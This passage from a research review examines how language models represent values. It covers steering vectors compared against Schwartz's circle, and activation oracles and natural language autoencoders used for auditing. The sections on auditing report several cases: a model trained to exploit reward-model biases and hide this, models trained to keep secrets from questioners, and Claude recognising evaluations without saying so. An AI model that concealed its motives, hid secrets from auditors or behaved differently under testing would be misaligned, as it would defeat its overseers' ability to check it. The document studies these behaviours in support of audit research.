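Before measuring similarity, they subtracted the average of all 20 vectors from each one. This removes whatever the vectors have in common, such as the difference between human and machine writing, but it can also give a negative similarity to vectors that originally pointed almost the same way. For example, (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98. Their average is (10, 0), and subtracting it leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), whose similarity is −1. Two values can therefore count as opposites on this measure even though steering towards either one has nearly the same effect.

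### Seven methods and the same circle

The researchers ranked the 190 pairs once by measured similarity and once by predicted similarity, then correlated the two rankings. The table shows the results for Qwen3.5-9B before and after instruction tuning, the training that turns a base model into a chat assistant. The last column shows how much more often, in percentage points, the steered base model picked the answer that appealed to the target value.

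| Method | Built from | Correlation, base model | Correlation, instruction-tuned | Gain on the target value, base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering (raw activations) | Activations | 0.22 | 0.13 | – |
| COLD-Steer | Outputs | 0.03 | −0.06 | 5.5 |
| OPT | Outputs | 0.11 | 0.06 | 9.6 |
| BiPO | Outputs | 0.12 | −0.01 | 8.9 |
| ODESteer | Activations | 0.27 | 0.21 | 9.7 |
| SphericalSteer | Activations | 0.40 | 0.20 | 9.4 |
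| Difference in means | Activations | 0.46 | 0.24 | 11.7 |
| SAS (sparse autoencoder features) | Activations | 0.51 | 0.33 | 10.0 |

Methods trained on outputs can produce any vector that makes the model choose the right answer, because their training doesn't keep the vector close to how the model represents the value. OPT raised the target value about as much as SAS did, but its vectors matched the circle less closely than the unsteered activations did.

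On Llama-3.1-8B, steering gains were 17.6 to 19.9 points for the difference in means, SphericalSteer and SAS, but only 6.0 to 7.5 points for the methods trained on outputs. The conclusion that the two kinds of method steer about equally well therefore rests mainly on the Qwen results.

Even the best correlation, 0.51, is moderate, and the circle accounts for about a quarter of the variation in the ranking (0.51² ≈ 0.26). The paper puts the odds of this arising by chance at less than one in ten trillion, but that calculation treats the 190 pairs as independent when they come from only 20 vectors. A fairer test would shuffle the value names many times and count how often a random arrangement fits as well. The correlation for SAS was nevertheless stable, staying between 0.44 and 0.51 when the researchers used new examples or paraphrased all the questions and answers.

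Larger models fitted the circle better. For the difference in means, the correlation rose from 0.25 in the Qwen3.5 model with 0.8 billion parameters to 0.46 in the one with nine billion, and from 0.13 to 0.41 between the smallest and largest Gemma 3 models tested. But Gemma-4-31B, a newer and much larger model, reached only 0.38.

Every method's correlation fell after instruction tuning. Abootorabi and colleagues suggest that this further training erodes the value structure a model learned from human text. Another possibility is that chat models answer most questions in one assistant-like style, which would leave smaller differences between values for the vectors to capture. The full comparison covers only one pair of models, so it can't show how general the fall is. It matters in practice because nearly all users talk to instruction-tuned models. (Han and colleagues' evidence for the circle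 came from one such model, and only from what its prompted and intrinsic vectors share.)

### Effects on compatible and opposed values

The circle also predicts how steering towards one value should affect the others. To test this, Abootorabi and colleagues steered towards each value in turn and measured the change in accuracy on the other 19, which gives 380 combinations per method.

Some vectors strongly affect every value, and some values are easy to raise with any vector. To remove both patterns, the researchers subtracted the averages for each steered value and each measured value. They then grouped the pairs of steered and measured values by distance on the circle and checked whether the remaining effect declined steadily from neighbours to opposites. A score of 1 means a perfect decline, and a negative score means opposed values gained more than neighbours.

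| Methods | Qwen3.5-9B, base | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Built from activations | 0.33 to 0.83 | 0.43 to 0.99 |
| Trained on outputs | 0.08 to 0.20 | below 0 |

So vectors arranged more like the circle also have effects that follow it more closely. But each score is a rank correlation over only ten distances, so it has to reach about 0.65 to be distinguishable from chance. The best methods score well above that, while ODESteer scores only 0.33 on Qwen.

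The paper describes the pattern as lifting compatible values and suppressing opposed ones, which may be too strong. Suppose steering towards Stimulation raises accuracy on Hedonism by 6 points and on Conformity by 2, and the average effect is 4. Subtracting the average leaves +2 and −2, so Conformity seems suppressed although it rose. The scores show that opposed values gain less than compatible ones, but a developer would need the figures before the subtraction to learn whether opposed values fall.

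Abootorabi and colleagues also argue that the geometry of a method's vectors predicts these effects better than the method's success on the target value does. Across 14 combinations of method and model, one measure of transfer had a correlation of 0.84 with geometry and 0.78 with success on the target. That difference is too small to mean much with so few cases, though the gap was larger (0.18) on a measure based on Schwartz's groups.

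### Arguments with several labels

People often appeal to more than one value in a real argument. Someone who defends free school meals may care about both the children in her own town and equality for everyone. An annotator would label her argument with both Benevolence and Universalism, so it would count as an example of each. Since people tend to combine compatible values, this overlap in labels alone could make the vectors for those values similar.

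Imagine a model in which two values have unrelated directions *p* and *q*, at right angles and equally long. If 30% of the examples for each value also express the other, the difference in means gives

*v*₁ = *p* + 0.3*q* and *v*₂ = *q* + 0.3*p*

The cosine similarity of these two vectors is 0.6 / 1.09 = 0.55, although the model represents the values as having nothing in common. If neighbours on the circle often overlap and opposites rarely do, a circle will appear in the vectors even if there is none in the model.

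Mittal, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *VIAS*, show how strong this effect can be. They studied 21 organisational values, such as confidentiality and innovation, using workplace scenarios that usually involve several values at once. When they compared answers that followed all of a scenario's values with answers that violated them, the vectors for different values had cosine similarities of 0.91 to 0.94. To isolate a single value, they then had the model answer the same scenario under two prompts, one listing all the relevant values and one leaving out that value. They kept a pair of answers only if a judge found that the second answer no longer complied with the omitted value but still followed at least half of the others. The similarities fell to between 0.09 and 0.45, so most of the original similarity evidently came from how the examples were chosen. Even so, the new vectors did not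 give independent control over each value.

Abootorabi and colleagues tested for the problem by building new vectors, favouring arguments with a single label when they sampled. On Qwen, the correlation fell from 0.51 to 0.31 for SAS and from 0.46 to 0.32 for the difference in means. On Llama, the correlation for the difference in means fell less, from 0.50 to 0.43. Correlations for the methods trained on outputs stayed near zero, so the two kinds of method still differed.

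The researchers note that the correlation for raw activations also fell, from 0.22 to 0.12 on Qwen, and attribute some of the drop to the different mix of arguments. That may be right, but overlapping labels would inflate the raw figure too, since it is also an average over each value's examples. Only about half of the new samples had a single label, so removing the remaining overlap might lower the correlations further. Overlapping labels would also produce the contrast between methods, because an average includes everything its examples share, whereas a vector trained to flip an answer doesn't have to.

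The behavioural evidence has the same weakness, because the test questions come from the same collection. If a test argument for Universalism also appeals to Benevolence, a vector for Benevolence should raise the model's score on that argument even if the two values are not linked in the model.

An experiment with Moral Foundations Theory is some evidence against the view that double labels explain all of the structure. The theory divides six moral concerns into two families, one about individuals (care and equality) and one about holding groups together (such as loyalty and authority). The researchers used only posts that at least three annotators had all assigned to the same single concern. Vectors built from activations were still more similar for concerns from the same family than for concerns from different families, by 0.04 to 0.10 in cosine similarity. For raw activations, the difference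 was at most 0.002. Some structure therefore remains without double labels, but the difference is small and shows only two broad groups rather than a circle of 20 values.

A direct control would count how often each pair of values shares an argument in the samples, then check whether the circle predicts the vectors' similarity beyond what those counts predict.

### The circle as a standard for models

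Psychologists have good reasons to use the circle for people, including evidence from many cultures and the links to behaviour noted in *Beyond Independent Labels* (2026). They find the circle by comparing many people. Those who give Security a high priority tend to do the same for Tradition and to care less about Stimulation. *Steering Geometry* uses a different kind of measurement, comparing 20 vectors within one model.

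Some values also conflict because people have to choose between them. Nobody can spend the same weekend at a family ceremony and on a solo climbing trip. A model can write one answer about tradition and another about adventure without having to choose, so it could use all 20 words correctly even if its activations don't arrange them in a circle. A low correlation is therefore weak evidence that a vector has lost a word's meaning, and a high one may reflect which values people mention together.

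The equal steps of 18° are also an assumption, since the borders between values are only conventional. The list of 20 divides Universalism into four values but leaves Stimulation whole, so Universalism takes up 72° of the circle and Stimulation only 18°. With the original ten values, equal spacing would give each 36°. Abootorabi and colleagues acknowledge that even human questionnaire data fit the circle only approximately. They did not run the same calculation on human answers, so readers cannot tell whether 0.51 is far below the human figure or close to it.

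A good score for the order of values can also hide confusion between two of them. *Context-Value-Action Architecture for Value-Driven Large Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that a model trained to check whether behaviour fits a person's values arranged the values in nearly the right circular order, scoring 0.75 out of 1. The same analysis suggests that the model may confuse Achievement with Self-Direction. Because these values are fairly close together on the circle, confusing them barely lowers a score for order, but a user who wants independence would notice getting career advice instead.

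The effects of steering may be easier to predict from how values relate within the model than from how they relate in people. *Are the Values of LLMs Structurally Aligned with Humans?* (2025) graphed how values influence one another in two small models, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B. The graphs differed from Schwartz's theory, and steering produced fewer unexpected changes when the researchers predicted its effects from the model's own graph than from graphs based on human knowledge. Role-play prompts disturbed more values than sparse autoencoder features did.

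The human circle is still relevant to anyone who steers with value words, because readers give those words their human meanings. A developer who turns up a "Security" vector will expect the model to respect rules more and take fewer risks, and needs to know if it does something else. It is therefore reasonable to test models against the circle, although a model that departs from it has not necessarily misunderstood the words.

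## Descriptions read out of activations

The experiments described so far start with a value word and look for something inside the model that matches it. Researchers also work in the other direction, taking an activation from a running model and having a language model describe it in ordinary English. An auditor who distrusts a chatbot's statements about its own values could read these descriptions instead. She would need to know whether to believe a description such as "cares about the user's welfare".

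### Two labels for one feature

The simplest descriptions are labels for single features, meaning neurons or the directions that a sparse autoencoder finds. A label usually summarizes the texts that activate a feature most, as Han and colleagues' labels for value neurons do. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, point out that such a label leaves out how the feature affects the model's output. One of their features responds mainly to sentences about competition in business and finance, so the usual label would be something like "business competition". But when the researchers amplify the feature, the model writes about war, apparently because the feature promotes the word "war" in phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

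One method of labeling a feature by its effect is to find which tokens its direction makes more or less likely, as Han and colleagues did for value vectors, and show a language model the 50 tokens it promotes most and the 50 it suppresses most. Another version amplifies the feature on random prompts and records which tokens' scores change most.

The researchers tested the labels in two ways. In the input test, a language model used a label to write five sentences that should activate the feature and five that shouldn't. In the output test, the researchers amplified the labelled feature and two random ones, and a judge picked which of the three resulting sets of texts matched the label, so guessing would succeed a third of the time. For features in Gemma-2-2B's residual stream, the usual labels passed the output test about 49% of the time, and labels based on a feature's effects on the output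 passed 55 to 57% of the time. The usual labels did better on the input test. Labels that drew on both kinds of evidence generally did best on both tests.

This casts some doubt on Han and colleagues' finding that few of their neurons' labels related to values. A neuron that responds to the endings of stories might still make exciting words more likely, and one labelled "tradition" might not favour traditional choices. Labelling the same neurons by their effects would show how often what a neuron responds to differs from what it does.

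### Asking an activation a question

A label is fixed, but an auditor may want to ask something specific. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to answer questions about another model's activations. The oracle's prompt contains a question and a row of placeholder tokens. After the oracle's second layer, the method adds an activation *v* from the other model to the oracle's own activation *h* at each placeholder:

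*h*′ = *h* + |*h*| · *v* / |*v*|

The method rescales *v* to the length of *h* before adding it. If *h* has length 10 and *v* is (3, 4), the method adds (6, 8). The oracle then answers in words without seeing the text the other model was processing.

The oracles trained on about a million examples. Some were questions about the system prompt the other model was following ("What is the assistant's tone?"), some were yes-or-no questions about a text, and the rest were requests for the words just before or after the activations.

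The tests used models that other researchers had trained to keep a secret. In one game, a model gives hints about a word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that reads activations. When a model was following a hidden, encoded instruction, the oracle identified the instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52%. On one of the three secret-keeping tasks, clever prompting worked better than the oracle.

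In a test more closely related to values, Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned six models on harmful advice about money, medicine or extreme sports, and gave the oracle the difference between each model's activations before and after fine-tuning. The oracle identified the subject of the bad advice about as well as an existing method did. But a description like "gives risky financial advice" could apply to a model that values excitement, one that is indifferent to users' savings, or one that has only learned to imitate its examples.

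The oracles' training may also make them better at detecting values set by a prompt than values intrinsic to the model. Many of the training questions are about personality, but in those examples the personality came from a system prompt. The secret-keeping results show that oracles can also find things a model learned in training, though a secret word is a much more definite target than a value.

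### Copies of the model under study

Each of these oracles is a further-trained copy of either the model whose activations it reads or the model that one was fine-tuned from. Evidence from Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) suggests that using a copy helps. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, they trained models to describe what their features encode, how changes to their activations affect their outputs, and which input tokens influenced an answer. A model generally explained its own computations better than a different model did, even when the other model was more capable.

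The correct answers in that study came from existing interpretability methods, so the models could also learn those methods' mistakes. The result is compatible with Blandfort and Pawar's finding that models predict their own behaviour poorly. Li and colleagues trained their models on descriptions of particular internal states, and a model can describe a feature correctly without being able to predict what it will do.

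Training an oracle on the model it will audit can backfire. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) made versions of Qwen3-8B that each hid one of five words, and trained oracles on activations from different versions. The table shows how often the oracles found the hidden word when the model would give hints.

| Oracle trained on activations from | Exact word | Word or a close associate |
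|---|---|---|
| The original model | 94% | 99% |
| A model hiding a different word | 71% | 86% |
| A model hiding the same word | 35% | 51% |

A probe could still detect the word inside the oracles that failed to report it, so the information had reached them but their later layers suppressed it. On models trained to refuse all questions about the secret, every oracle did worse and the differences between oracles were smaller.

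A likely reason is that the oracle learned to ignore the hidden word, which was in the background of every training example and never helped answer a question. The same could easily happen with a value. If training has made a chatbot cautious in every reply, an oracle trained on that chatbot may learn to leave caution out of its answers, and an auditor would wrongly conclude that the chatbot isn't cautious. Bersia and Gaintseva tested words rather than values, so this is a guess. On their evidence, an oracle trained on the original model is the safer choice.

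### From an activation to text and back

An oracle has to learn from questions with known answers, and nobody has a list of the values behind a million activations. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, found a way to train without one. They start with two copies of the model under study. One, the activation verbaliser, receives a single activation in place of a token and writes four or five short passages about it. The other, the reconstructor, reads only this text and tries to rebuild the activation. Training rewards the verbaliser when the rebuilt activation *ĥ* is close to the original *h*. The measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

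FVE = 1 − mean |*h* − *ĥ*|² / mean |*h* − *h̄*|²

Here *h̄* is the average activation. A reconstructor that always returned this average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1.

Untrained copies produced nonsense, so the researchers first had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and describe the information in them that a model would need to predict the next words. Training both copies on these descriptions gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raised it to 0.6 to 0.8. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French lowered the score only slightly, so the two copies probably weren't using a private code.

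The descriptions also became more informative during training, though sometimes only slightly. On one classification test, accuracy for Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86%. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that a language model given the original text would probably do well on all of these tests.

They see an advantage in not asking the verbaliser a question. When they trained their own oracles, rewording a question shifted the scores by about 10%, and one oracle's explanation of a model's answer about bypassing electronic locks was an invented story about memorable brand names. A question like "Does this model value honesty?" would have the same problem, because it suggests an answer regardless of what the activation contains.

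### A planted motive and a rigged tool

The best evidence that these descriptions can reveal anything like a value comes from a model that was trained to have a particular motive. Other researchers had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on documents about an invented study that listed 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate. They then trained it to exploit most of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had an auditing agent investigate why this model behaved oddly.

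The agent could discover the motive without access to the training data when it used the verbaliser. When it used a sparse autoencoder, it found features for particular habits, such as adding chocolate, but not the reason behind them. The choice of layer also mattered a good deal, because descriptions from a verbaliser trained on a later layer mentioned the habits but never the reward models.

The verbaliser was a copy of the model with the planted motive, trained on the same documents, so its descriptions may have come partly from its own training rather than from the activation. The researchers see the result as drawing out the model's latent knowledge, which is just as useful for an audit, but the result is weaker evidence that the motive was active when the model added the chocolate. Giving the same verbaliser activations from an ordinary Haiku would help separate the two sources, since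 any mention of reward-model bias would then have to come from the verbaliser.

Another of their cases shows how a description can mislead a reader about values. Claude Opus 4.6 had to solve an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491, using a tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492. It reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. At that point, the verbaliser's description referred to deception, so an auditor reading it might conclude that Claude is willing to deceive users.

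However, the descriptions of the preceding tokens did not mention deception. A separate method that traces how features influence an output indicated that Claude had worked out 491 before using the tool and relied mainly on that answer. The researchers concluded that Claude had noticed the discrepancy and had not planned to deceive anyone. The word "deception" could fit either a noticed discrepancy or a plan to deceive, so they needed other evidence to choose between the two.

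### False statements about the input

Many statements in these descriptions can be checked against the text the model was reading, and a large share are false. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (2026), a post by a team in the MATS research programme, reports that statements from Anthropic's Opus 4.6 verbaliser were true 64% of the time when they concerned the theme of the text, 28% for named entities and 24% for details. For a passage about Korean historical records, for example, the verbaliser named a source that the passage never mentions.

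A value term is probably more like a theme than a detail, which is mildly encouraging. But the 64% figure is for statements about the text, and readers can't confirm from the text that a model acted out of kindness.

The MATS team also tested whether good reconstruction depends on true descriptions. They trained one pair of Qwen2.5-7B copies in the usual way. For another pair, they told Claude to make every statement in the starting descriptions false. Claude Opus 4.8 then judged the verbalisers' statements.

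| Measure | Usual start | False start |
|---|---|---|
| FVE before reinforcement learning | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE afterwards | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| True statements before reinforcement learning | 21% | 0.08% |
| True statements afterwards | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The pair first trained on made-up descriptions rebuilt activations almost as well as the usual pair, although over 99% of its statements were false. One reason may be that Claude still quoted the last word of each text correctly even when told to make everything up. Training only on the paragraph about the last word gave an FVE of 0.67. Reinforcement learning also made the usual pair less truthful. These results come from a small model and a small dataset. The Opus 4.6 verbaliser is far more accurate, although its FVE is only 0.61.

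In another run, the team tried to plant an attitude by ending every starting description with "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." Reinforcement learning removed the sentence within 100 steps, presumably because a sentence that never changes takes up space without helping to identify any activation.

This is reassuring about false attitudes, but true ones could disappear from the descriptions for the same reason. If a model is honest in every reply, honesty adds roughly the same thing to its activations everywhere. That contribution is part of the average *h̄*, which the reconstructor can supply without any text, so mentioning honesty doesn't improve the reconstruction. Its absence from the verbaliser's descriptions is therefore little evidence that the model lacks it. Values that appear only in some replies should be easier to find.

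### Identifying an activation without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that even perfect reconstruction wouldn't show that a description is a good explanation. They imagine an activation described as responding to words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and as "the model deciding to soften bad news". The words identify the activation, while the claim about softening bad news explains what it does. But the reconstructor may be able to rebuild the activation without that claim, and the claim isn't rewarded for being true.

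The same problem arises with values. In an invented example, a model tells a user that her weak poem is lovely. The activation is (4, 3) and the average activation is (0, 0), so the FVE for this one activation is 1 − |*h* − *ĥ*|² / 25. Three descriptions lead the reconstructor to different points:

| Description | Rebuilt activation | FVE |
|---|---|---|
| Praise for a weak poem | (4, 2) | 0.960 |
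| Praise for a weak poem, out of kindness | (4, 2.2) | 0.974 |
| Praise for a weak poem, to win the user's approval | (4, 2.4) | 0.986 |

If the model praised the poem out of kindness, the false description scores best, because the reconstructor maps words to points in activation space and the point for the words about approval happens to be closer. The score does not depend on why the model praised the poem.

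Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, measured how often this kind of error goes unnoticed, using one released pair based on Qwen2.5-7B. A description counted as better if the reconstructor's output was closer to the real activation. The verbaliser's own description beat descriptions of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. But when another model changed a single claim in it, for example from "trademark" to "copyright", the original beat the altered version only 60% of the time (95% interval 47 to 73%), which could be chance. On average, a false claim increased the reconstruction error by 0.06 degrees, while rewording a description without changing its meaning increased it by 1.78 degrees.

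The study treats the verbaliser's original description as true, but this is doubtful because the MATS team found few true statements with the same base model. If "trademark" was often as wrong as "copyright", even a reconstructor that could recognise true claims would have scored near 50%. Denamganaï also used only 35 conversations and tested only claims about the text, not claims about a model's plans or intentions. The result still suggests that a small change of wording, such as replacing "kindness" with "approval", might barely affect the score.

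### The developers' position

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had already acknowledged much of this. They write that their training objective doesn't require a description to be related in meaning to the activation, and that the verbaliser may infer things the activation doesn't contain. They advise reading descriptions for themes, giving more weight to claims that recur at neighbouring tokens, and testing any hypothesis with another method. They also found that deleting true claims about the text harmed reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too unreliable to use for checking individual claims. Anthropic's public announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), is less cautious and says that activations "encode Claude's thoughts".

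The researchers tested whether editing a description could change Claude's output. In one test, Claude was completing a couplet, and the verbaliser's description suggested it planned to rhyme with "rabbit". They replaced the rabbit with a mouse throughout the description, rebuilt the activation from both versions, and steered Claude with the difference. The rhyme changed as intended about half the time. In another test, Claude's system prompt offered a reward for even numbers, but the user asked for an odd one. Changing "rewarded" to "penalised" in a description made Claude more likely to follow the user's request.

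Šekrst and Geld see value in these checks but think they show less than the researchers claim. The edit about rewards may have worked like a new instruction, so it doesn't necessarily show that Claude had a belief about rewards. The same applies to the poem. Steering towards "approval" might produce more flattery regardless of the model's original motive.

The main objection to these descriptions is that other methods of checking them are least available where an audit most needs them. For example, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used descriptions to detect when Claude recognised a test without saying so. Descriptions mentioned testing in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and in 4% of ordinary coding sessions. Making the prompts more realistic generally lowered the share of transcripts with such mentions or left it unchanged. These results are good evidence that activations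 differ between tests and normal use, but the difference could be a response to artificial wording rather than a belief about being tested.

Šekrst and Geld recommend reporting the identifying and explanatory parts of a description separately, and testing a sample of the explanations by intervention. They would also assume that claims that can't be checked are wrong at least as often as claims that can. For Opus 4.6, that would mean an error rate of at least 36%, even for themes.

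### Testing a value term

None of these experiments tests whether a description names the right value. The experiment with the planted motive comes closest, but it covered one unusual aim in one model, which had been trained on documents that stated the aim explicitly. The experiments with secret words and harmful advice are less relevant. An auditor who reads "values Security" in a description therefore has no error rate for such statements.

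Researchers could test whether a verbaliser or oracle gets information about a model's values from its activations by fine-tuning copies of the model towards different known values and giving each copy the same dilemmas. They would record the activations just before each copy begins its answer, when the text is still identical. A single verbaliser or oracle, built from the original model, would then try to identify each copy's value. If it succeeded, the information must have come from the activations, because neither the text nor the verbaliser's training would differ between copies.

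Even a correct name would only identify the copy. To test the description as an explanation, the researchers would need dilemmas in which rival motives lead to different choices. For example, the poet might say that she is entering a competition tomorrow and that earlier flattery has embarrassed her, but that she still hopes to hear the poem is good. Kindness should lead the model to mention the weak lines, while a motive to win her approval should lead it to praise them. If the description was "kindness" and the model praised the poem anyway, the auditor would have a reason to doubt the description, even if it reconstructed the activation well.
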